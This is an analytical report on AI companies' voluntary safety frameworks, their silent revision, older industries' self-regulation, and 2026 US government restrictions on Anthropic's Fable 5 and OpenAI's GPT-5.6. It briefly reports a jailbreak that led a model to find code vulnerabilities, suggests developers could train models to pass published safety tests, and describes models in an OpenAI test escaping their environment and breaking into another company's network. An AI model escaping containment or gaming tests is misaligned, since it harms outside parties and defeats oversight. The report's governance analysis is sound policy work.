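A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. For *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks. He traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven of the companies. He counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, who must act, when a duty applies or how strong it is.

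Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 75 percent weakened, removed or relocated a duty. The revisions also added 173 commitments. If these count as changes too, that share falls to just under half. A count cannot show whether the new duties make up for the old ones, because it gives a promise to pause development the same weight as a promise to update a web page.

Companies often failed to tell readers what they had changed. In the eight revisions that came with some explanation, companies did not mention 30 percent of material changes. They referred only vaguely to another 34 percent, for example by mentioning a group of commitments without identifying which had changed or whether they had become stronger or weaker. xAI explained none of its four revisions. Companies gave no clear explanation for 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings,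 though the gap nearly disappears if a vague reference counts as disclosure.

Zhu was the only human coder and decided the disputed cases. A language model from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, did the first pass and the repeat checks. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the individual examples, which anyone can check against the published texts.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, set a danger level for models that accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration. Version 3.0 mentions only acceleration "from historical rates". xAI withdrew a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards by attacking them. But DeepMind's next version, 3.1, strengthened more commitments than it weakened, and Meta's 2026 revision added 57 new ones.

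Several companies have made their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Before its 2026 revision, Anthropic's policy said that the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in similar circumstances. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lead companies to lower their standards together, because each company measures itself against a baseline that the others can move. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's reply that a fixed threshold may put a careful developer at a disadvantage.

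Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of these frameworks, has changed most visibly. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. The second version, a year later, replaced this passage with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the unilateral pause altogether.

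This time Anthropic (2026) explained its changes at length, writing that it had learned much about the policy's "benefits and its shortcomings". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". But Zhu counted 27 material changes in that revision that Anthropic did not mention in more than 14,000 words of explanation.

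The new approach is visible in the table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8. The first section is "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety", and an appendix is titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". The policy has dropped the promise to stop unilaterally but kept duties of disclosure, since it still provides for published risk reports and external review of them.

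The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He regretted this because he thought the earlier promises had done good as long as the company treated breaking them as a serious matter.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, so that readers can compare the list with the text. This would be a modest duty, because a company could still loosen its framework. People outside the company would know what it had loosened.

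### Why companies cut tests that they want everyone to run

Anthropic's reasoning follows the pattern of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers, A and B, each earn $100 million from a new model if both test fully. A company that cuts its tests saves $10 million and, by releasing its model earlier, takes $30 million in sales from a rival that is still testing. But each company that cuts its tests makes a serious accident more likely, and the resulting loss of public trust costs both companies an expected $20 million.

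If only A cuts, it earns 100 + 10 + 30 − 20 = 120, while B earns 100 − 30 − 20 = 50. If both cut, neither takes sales from the other, and each earns 100 + 10 − 40 = 70.

| Profit in $ million | B tests fully | B cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A 100, B 100 | A 50, B 120 |
| A cuts tests | A 120, B 50 | A 70, B 70 |

Both companies prefer the 100 they each get if both test to the 70 they each get if both cut testing. But each gains 20 by cutting, whatever the other does, so both cut and end up with 70. A mutual promise to test does not change the payoffs in the table.

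A penalty of more than $20 million for cutting tests makes testing the better choice for both companies. With a $25 million penalty, a company that cuts tests while the other doesn't earns $95 million instead of $120 million. The penalty must be higher if violations are hard to detect, because a company weighs it by the chance of having to pay. If officials catch only one violation in four, it must exceed $80 million.

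The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If it bound only A, B would cut its tests and leave A with 50. A would have good reason to refuse that arrangement and to support a law that also covered B. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. The table shows how an executive could sincerely hold that view while dropping a unilateral promise. Eucken would still want to know whether the law also kept smaller competitors out.

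Reputation can take the place of a fine. If customers would withdraw more than $20 million of business from a company that skipped its tests, promises would be enough, provided the customers always found out. If they found out only one time in four, they would again have to withdraw more than $80 million. Compliance studies therefore help enforce promises by showing customers which ones were broken, though a score based on public documents won't reflect a test that a company quietly shortened.

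Companies can also have reason to keep a promise when they compete repeatedly. Suppose both companies release a new model every year, and once either cuts its tests, both cut them in every later round. The first to cut gains 20 now but loses 30 in each later round, the difference between 100 and 70. If the rival notices the cut at once, continuing to test is more profitable as long as each company values profit next year at least 40 percent as much as profit this year. If the cut stays hidden for two releases, the required figure rises to about 63 percent. A developer that expects the next model to decide the whole race may not value later rounds that highly, and with many developers it is harder to tell which ones have cut their tests.

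This makes the clauses about rivals look somewhat better. A company that will test unless its competitor stops avoids the worst result, 50, and its threat to stop too gives the competitor a reason to keep testing. But if A cuts its tests because it wrongly believes B has done so, B's clause also takes effect, and both end up with 70 although neither wanted to go first. Such clauses would be safer if an outsider had to confirm what the rival had done.

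The figures are invented, and different ones can remove the dilemma. If cutting its tests cost a company more than $40 million in expected accidents, it would test even without a promise. The table also covers only the two companies. An epidemic that a model helped to cause would mostly harm people who had no part in the companies' agreement, so a level of testing that suited both companies might still be too low for the public.

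### The case for voluntary commitments

Seven companies voluntarily promised red-teaming in July 2023, before the EU AI Act or any American frontier law was in force. Nobody had much experience of testing models for dangerous abilities, so a detailed statute written that year might have locked in poor methods. Voluntary commitments let companies try different approaches, which Wang and colleagues list as an advantage of such measures. They add that a company can use one approach across countries with different legal systems, and can design it to work well instead of merely to reduce its legal risk.

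Some of these experiments have become law. Anthropic describes its view of good risk governance as "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that built on company frameworks. In a finding reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but said it was legislating because not every developer reported consistently or sufficiently.

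That history supports using voluntary commitments as a source of rules. It gives less support to leaving them voluntary, because the practice that lawmakers copied had spread unevenly. But if a law requires a framework and leaves its content to the developer, the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticized can become part of the legal duty.

Speed is another advantage. The six signatories of the September accord agreed on deadlines within ten weeks, and a company can add a test as soon as it discovers a new danger. But it can also remove tests just as quickly. A company could keep most of the benefit by strengthening its framework at any time but giving public notice before weakening it.

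Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) judged the September accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard of self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). His favorable view of the accord's content is reasonable, because external auditors and board committees are worth trying, and six companies can learn how to run them before a legislature decides whether to require them of every frontier developer. Wang and colleagues also caution that there is still little evidence on whether binding AI rules work better than voluntary ones. A poor record of keeping promises does not prove that a statute would do better, since a weak authority may fail to enforce it.

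## What do older industries show about negotiated commitments?

The AI pledges date only from 2023, so older industries provide better evidence of how such promises turn out over a decade or more. European carmakers missed the target they had agreed with the European Commission. American chemical companies that joined a safety program cut pollution no faster than those that stayed out, though the program may have prevented accidents. American nuclear operators created an inspection body that appears to work, but a powerful regulator backs it.

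### The carmakers' agreement on carbon dioxide

In March 1998 ACEA, the association of European carmakers, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008. The 1995 average was 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU* page on the agreement, so the target meant a 25 percent cut. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers' associations accepted the same target for 2009. Each association had to meet its target as a group, so a company that kept selling heavy cars could hope that other members would make up the difference.

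| | Target for the average new car | Target date | Average in laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 agreement | 140 g/km | 2008 (2009 for Japanese and Korean makers) | About 154 g/km in 2008 and 146 in 2009 |
| 2009 regulation | 130 g/km | 2012, with a phase-in until 2015 | About 132 g/km in 2012 and 120 in 2015 |

By 2008 the industry had made about 70 percent of the promised cut. The European Commission (2010) concluded that its strategy, which also relied on labels and car taxes, had "only partly achieved" its aims. The agreement did not produce all of the carmakers' progress. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (Transport & Environment, 2009) attributes the fuel-saving models of the final years to record oil prices, new car taxes and the approaching regulation. A similar Swiss agreement also failed. Its target for the end of 2008 was 6.4 liters per 100 kilometers, and Transport & Environment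 reported a result of 7.14.

The failure led the EU to make the targets binding. The regulation of April 2009 aimed at an average of 130 grams by 2012, according to the European Parliament's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2009). It set each manufacturer a target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and imposed a penalty for every gram above it. Average emissions in laboratory tests then fell about twice as fast as they had between 1995 and 2008.

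The improvement on the road was much smaller. Carmakers learned to prepare cars for the official test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, estimated that new cars emitted about 9 percent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001 and about 40 percent more by 2015. If the gap was 20 percent in 2008, road emissions would have fallen from about 185 grams to 168 by 2015, a drop of 9 percent, while the laboratory figure fell by 22 percent.

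The regulation has most of the features of a good general rule. It set the required result for every manufacturer in advance and let them choose the technology. But a binding target makes companies work on whatever inspectors measure, and the inspectors were measuring the wrong thing. AI developers could likewise respond to a published safety test by training a model to pass it.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

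A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. By 1990, 14 percent of Americans had a favorable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent ten years earlier, and most did not distinguish between companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt.

The program had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no level of emissions. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company decide how much. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never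 expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that plants file with the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants of about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the level they expected for a plant of its size and type, and tracked how the difference changed from year to year.

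Members improved no faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but the difference was not significant after the researchers controlled for lasting differences between plants. Companies that joined also tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen" that makes poor performers look like other companies.

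Over the same ten years, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so the association could truthfully have reported large improvements among its members. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the program had little to do with those improvements.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimates that participation reduced accidents by 69 percent, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year. A likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas steady emissions mostly harm the neighbors.

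The industry's reputation benefited too. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry had set up its self-regulatory body.

In 2005 the program began to require certification by outsiders. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the program between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

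The chemical industry's certifiers plausibly changed so little for two reasons. They checked whether a company followed a management code, so they could approve one whose emissions had not fallen. The law had also come to require most of what Responsible Care did. According to Quality Digest, 25 percent of the program went beyond legal requirements by 2002, down from 87 percent in 1988. The first reason matters for the six companies that agreed in the September accord to hire external auditors. If the auditors only check controls that each company designed for itself, they may change as little as those certifiers did.

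### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The strongest case for self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The national commission that investigated the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

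As the commission described it in 2011, a team of about 20 people, some permanent staff and some from rival utilities, inspects each nuclear site every two years. They spend two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and review. Once a year INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and reveals every site's grade, from one to five. An executive whose site got a four has to explain it on the spot, and a site that gets a five is shut down.

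INPO pays salaries that match the industry's, so it can hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect. Its 2010 budget was $99 million.

The industry's record improved greatly. The commission reports fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO, because every American nuclear utility belongs to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. Government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized some inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

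INPO had support that the chemical program lacked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant or revoke its license, and INPO reports serious problems to it. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors found pervasive safety failures at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner's response remained inadequate. INPO's concerns then prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. The owner submitted a plan to restart the plant, but an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

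Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to listen to INPO. They insure their plants against damage and interruptions through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, which charges less for sites with good INPO grades. A utility that left INPO, which none has done, would have to prove that it had equivalent oversight.

Insurance did not make American nuclear operators police one another until the shock of the Three Mile Island accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that they already had liability insurance before the accident. Since 1975, the law had also required them to share the cost of a major accident at any American plant, with payment due afterward. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but this history counts against relying on insurance alone.

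The Three Mile Island accident convinced nuclear utilities that a bad accident at one plant would hurt them all. That gave them a reason both to improve the worst plants and to hide embarrassing facts. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

Utilities also had less to lose by helping one another. King and Lenox point out that government regulation limited competition between them. A utility that taught another how to avoid an emergency shutdown did not lose customers to it.

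Some of this support is now weakening. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026) reports that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors belonged to INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to one of the nine said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled its own rules for small reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC's chair has defended a plan for fewer government inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But self-regulation works partly because of the regulator's oversight, and it would lose that support if the regulator retreated.

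### Reviews of voluntary agreements

The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) reviewed several such schemes and found their environmental effectiveness "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low". A tax on emissions keeps down the total cost of reducing pollution because the companies that can cut it most cheaply cut the most, while an agreement has no such mechanism unless its members negotiate one.

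A year later Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identified three common problems: poor performers join to improve their image, members do less than they promised when nobody can check, and companies that contribute nothing share the benefit. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later Tuck School of Business account of the research, King says effective programs have an outside threat to discipline members, impartial evaluation and a forum for changing the rules. The certification studies suggest that evaluation does little without an outside threat.

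The oil spill commission gives two examples of how voluntary programs can fail when no regulator backs them. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme. Its chairman ended the scheme four years later, judging it a failure, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the danger of falling house prices. Electric utilities managed coal ash under a voluntary plan until 2008, when a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

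Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. Drawing on aviation and nuclear power, they argue that industry bodies can use AI companies' expertise without overburdening the companies. But powerful government regulators also oversee both industries, so their success is better evidence for combining self-regulation with law than for replacing law.

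### Which conditions hold among frontier AI developers

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few leading companies, and they probably share a reputation. Trout expects that an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island would turn the public and regulators against the whole industry, so each developer has an interest in the others' safety. But nuclear operators understood this only after Three Mile Island, and AI has not had an accident on that scale.

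A shared danger may not restrain companies that are racing each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three developers that would all be ruined by a catastrophe at any one of them. Each still hurries because finishing sooner improves its chance of winning the market, and it counts only its own share of the risk its speed creates. They complete the most dangerous phase of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If one developer slows down on its own, its rivals slow down only partly, and risk falls much less than under a rule for all three. These figures depend on assumed inputs, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so they illustrate the incentive and are not a forecast.

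The developers therefore lack the weak competition that was one of the nuclear industry's main advantages. The September accord also has no regulator like the NRC behind it, although the European authorities' power to order an AI system off the market comes closer. Insurers do not yet make up for this. Trout found that AI insurance covered only small and medium accidents, and he thinks a mutual insurer for catastrophes is unlikely to form unless the government makes such insurance compulsory.

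AI developers are also harder to inspect than nuclear plants. American reactors stand at fixed sites and use a few known designs, whereas AI developers constantly change their products and guard their methods from competitors. Oil companies raised similar objections to copying INPO. The AI industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, says its field is "still in the early stages" of building channels for sharing safety information.

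Competition law is a further obstacle. If developers agree to pause work on a dangerous model, they restrict output, which is what Eucken feared from cartels. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explains that a pause to comply with a legal requirement would not violate antitrust law. A statute could therefore require a joint pause that companies might not be free to arrange privately.

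Lawmakers could create some of the missing conditions by giving a regulator power over every frontier developer and requiring insurance against catastrophes. If insurers then insisted on membership in an industry safety body, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does, the leading developers could use the body's admission rules to keep newcomers out. To prevent that, the law would have to guarantee membership to any company that met published terms.

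## What happens when the government intervenes model by model?

In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of a competing model at the White House's request. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, but officials did not publish a standard that the next developer could use to know what to expect. The episodes provide some evidence for Eucken's warnings about privilege and uncertainty, but less for his prediction that one intervention leads to another.

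### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. He had postponed a ceremony planned for May 21 because of concerns that the original text could hurt American competitiveness. The final text cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft.

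The order mainly concerns models that could help people break into computer systems. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House 2026), Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

1. Officials run classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the results make it a "covered frontier model".
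3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary, and this part of the order does not authorize a mandatory license for releasing a model. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the order does not change agencies' powers under other laws and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

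### The directive to Anthropic

In a letter that reached Anthropic on June 12, the department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, the company's new public model, and Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity system behind it. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

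In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, in which a user asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

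Officials gave a different account. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites another, who said the administration had first tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell which side judged the danger correctly without seeing that evaluation.

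The legal basis was also uncertain. The department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. In American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Anthropic did so. Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code, and the department itself has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on the answers and so extract the technology indirectly. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

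The government first relaxed the restrictions on June 26, when it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to companies and federal agencies, roughly 100 of them according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On June 30 it withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, address them and cooperate with the government. Because these terms were negotiated with one company, they gave other developers little guidance about their own models.

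### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the government since before the Anthropic directive. In late June, two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. An anonymous source said the request was made because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

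OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring, though not completely. The strongest version, Sol, found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself, so it stayed below the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. The company conceded in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI 2026) that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

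The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. It is unclear how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was taking part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that chief executive Sam Altman told his staff the government would approve access customer by customer.

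The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, then examined the model further while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had approved the launch, but a White House official said, "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI had still held back the model for almost two weeks, in an arrangement that it said should not become the "long-term default".

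### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the review framework on time. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The administration still declined to describe the framework and has since decided not to publish it, so developers and customers outside the selected group have no official text to plan by.

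Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft of the document in late July and submitted edits, according to press reports cited by Fortune (2026). The White House responded that it was consulting "many more" companies, and it invited a larger group to a meeting on August 4. But *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these talks. By then, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the document.

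The plan exempts open models, which people can download and run themselves (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). A general rule can exempt a whole class of models, but this exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. An open model that could hack as well as Mythos would be harder to control, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Officials may have reasoned that reviewing American open models would only help Chinese ones. That is an argument about competition, and other companies could have challenged it if it had been part of a published framework.

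Open-source developers need to see the framework even though they are exempt, because they would want to know whether the exemption is permanent before they spend a year training a model. A small developer of closed models needs the text even more, because it has to plan for a possible month of government access before its first partners can use the product.

### How voluntary is a request from the government?

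Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the arrangement is effectively a soft compliance system. She argues that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model endangers national security. Her assessment appears in Gao (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a Chinese report on the August meeting.

Kessler's testimony supports her. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary path. A senior official thus publicly linked the voluntary review to the export controls. According to Roytburg and Nolan, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, concluded that the country had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent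 rules.

The evidence on why OpenAI agreed is weaker. OpenAI disliked the limited launch but thought it was the fastest route to a wide release. A company might also accept a short delay to avoid blame for a cyberattack. No public document shows that officials threatened OpenAI.

### Congress asks for rules

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans questioned the government's approach in a letter to Lutnick (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. They also asked whether the department would use public rulemaking if it planned to apply such controls generally.

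Five Democratic senators followed on August 3 with a letter that called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a framework in statute (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They wanted to know how a company would learn of the case against it, reply with technical evidence, and appeal. They accepted intervention itself, writing that the government "cannot be passive" and should be able to act quickly when genuine risks arise.

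Anthropic had asked for much the same on the day of the directive, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress and the company therefore both objected to the form of the intervention, and Eucken's distinction is also about form.

### Eucken's predictions about spirals, privilege and uncertainty

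Eucken expected each intervention to create a problem that called for another. This partly happened in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two models, which made them unavailable to Americans too. Officials then had to decide which American companies and agencies could regain access to Mythos 5. On the same day, a rival launched a model of similar ability, and officials helped choose its customers.

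But the resemblance to the coal example is limited. The government was already talking to OpenAI before it wrote to Anthropic, so the restriction on GPT-5.6 may have had little to do with the earlier one. Trump had also ordered the framework ten days before the directive. And officials removed both restrictions instead of adding new ones to support them. Two cases in one summer are too few to show a spiral, but they show that officials who restrict a model soon end up deciding who may use it.

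There is more evidence of privilege. Three large developers could suggest changes to the rules for reviewing their own products, while most small developers could not read those rules. Customers on the approved lists also gained an advantage. A security company that gets a powerful model two weeks before its competitors can find its clients' weak points sooner and win business from those still waiting for it. For similar reasons, Eucken objected to licenses that depend on proof of need.

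The evidence does not show that officials meant to favor anyone. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about Anthropic's models before the letter went out. Amazon develops its own models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so a commercial motive is far from obvious. Kessler would not confirm the report and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* mentions speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. A published standard would have made such suspicions easier to confirm or dismiss.

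Uncertainty is the most plausible of the three harms, because it can hurt customers even if officials never intervene again. Suppose a bank can save $500,000 a year by building its fraud checks on an American model instead of a Chinese one that it runs on its own computers, but would lose $4 million if the American model were suddenly shut down. The American model is the better choice only if the chance of a shutdown is below one in eight each year. After June 2026, the bank has no published criterion for estimating that chance. It may choose the Chinese model or pay for a backup, even if American officials don't intend to shut anything down.

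The senators made this argument and added that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the directive. That is weak evidence of what customers did, since a share price can rise for many reasons. Eucken could cite German businessmen who wanted their money back within three years. Comparable figures for AI would show whether customers signed shorter contracts or moved to other models after June, but the senators offered none.

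### The case for discretion

Lawmakers cannot foresee every danger. In July, during an internal test at OpenAI, models escaped their test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to. A statute that listed dangerous abilities two years earlier might easily have left out this ability. Tests before release can also miss dangers. Anthropic, the US government and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and officials still heard of a new jailbreak afterwards. Whether or not that jailbreak was serious, the next one could be, so a government needs some power over models already in use.

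Officials may also have information they cannot publish. An intelligence agency might learn from an intercepted message that a hostile group is using a particular model to prepare an attack on hospitals. Publishing the evidence would reveal to the group that its messages were being intercepted. Keeping tests secret also prevents developers from training their models to pass them, whereas European carmakers knew the official emissions test and prepared their cars for it.

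The third reason is speed. Anthropic disabled its models within hours of the letter. A department that had to publish a draft rule and wait for comments would need months, and an attacker may need only days. The possible losses are also unequal, since customers would lose two weeks of use if a two-week restriction proved mistaken, but a mistaken decision to do nothing could allow an attack on a power grid.

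These are good reasons for letting officials act on incomplete evidence, but they do not justify everything the government did in 2026. The need to hide an intelligence source does not explain why the review procedure is secret, and urgency on June 12 does not explain why there were no published criteria in August. The argument from unequal losses also weakens with time, because with each week a mistake does more harm and officials have had longer to gather evidence.

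The choice of legal instrument made the June directive more disruptive than necessary. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that officials used export control because it was the only tool immediately available. But the danger of a jailbreak does not depend on the user's nationality. An American criminal could have used it, and a foreign engineer at Anthropic might have helped to fix it. Under a power designed for AI models, officials might have ordered the company to disable the risky function or restrict it to customers whose identity it had checked. Hundreds of millions of people could then have kept using the rest of the model.

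### How the law could limit an emergency power

A government can act quickly and still follow published conditions, as Eucken's monopoly office would have done. Several bills would give officials the power to block dangerous models. The table lists four limits that such a law could contain and compares them with the events of June. The time limits are only illustrations.

| | What the law could require | What happened in June 2026 |
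|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Evidence that a model gives substantial help in causing grave harm, and that the developer cannot or will not fix the problem in time | The letter cited military-intelligence uses without explaining which ones the models enabled |
| Duration | The order expires after 14 days unless officials renew it on new evidence | The controls lasted 18 days, until the department withdrew them after negotiations |
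| Stated reasons | Written reasons for the developer within two days and a public summary within seven | Anthropic received no details in the letter, and the public first read it when Bloomberg published it four days later |
| Court review | A judge hears a challenge within a week and can see the secret evidence | A customer sued after 11 days, and the department lifted the controls a week later |

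The trigger is the hardest part to write. Anthropic argued that the directive made no sense because rival models could do the same thing. If that was true, Fable 5 added little danger. But a regulator might conclude that all the models were too dangerous, and a law that exempted any developer with an equally risky competitor would exempt them all. It would be better to require an order to cover every model known to meet the condition. Officials would then have to test the competitors' models, and they could not single out a company they disliked. They might need a few days' grace to do the testing, since the first warning will usually concern one model.

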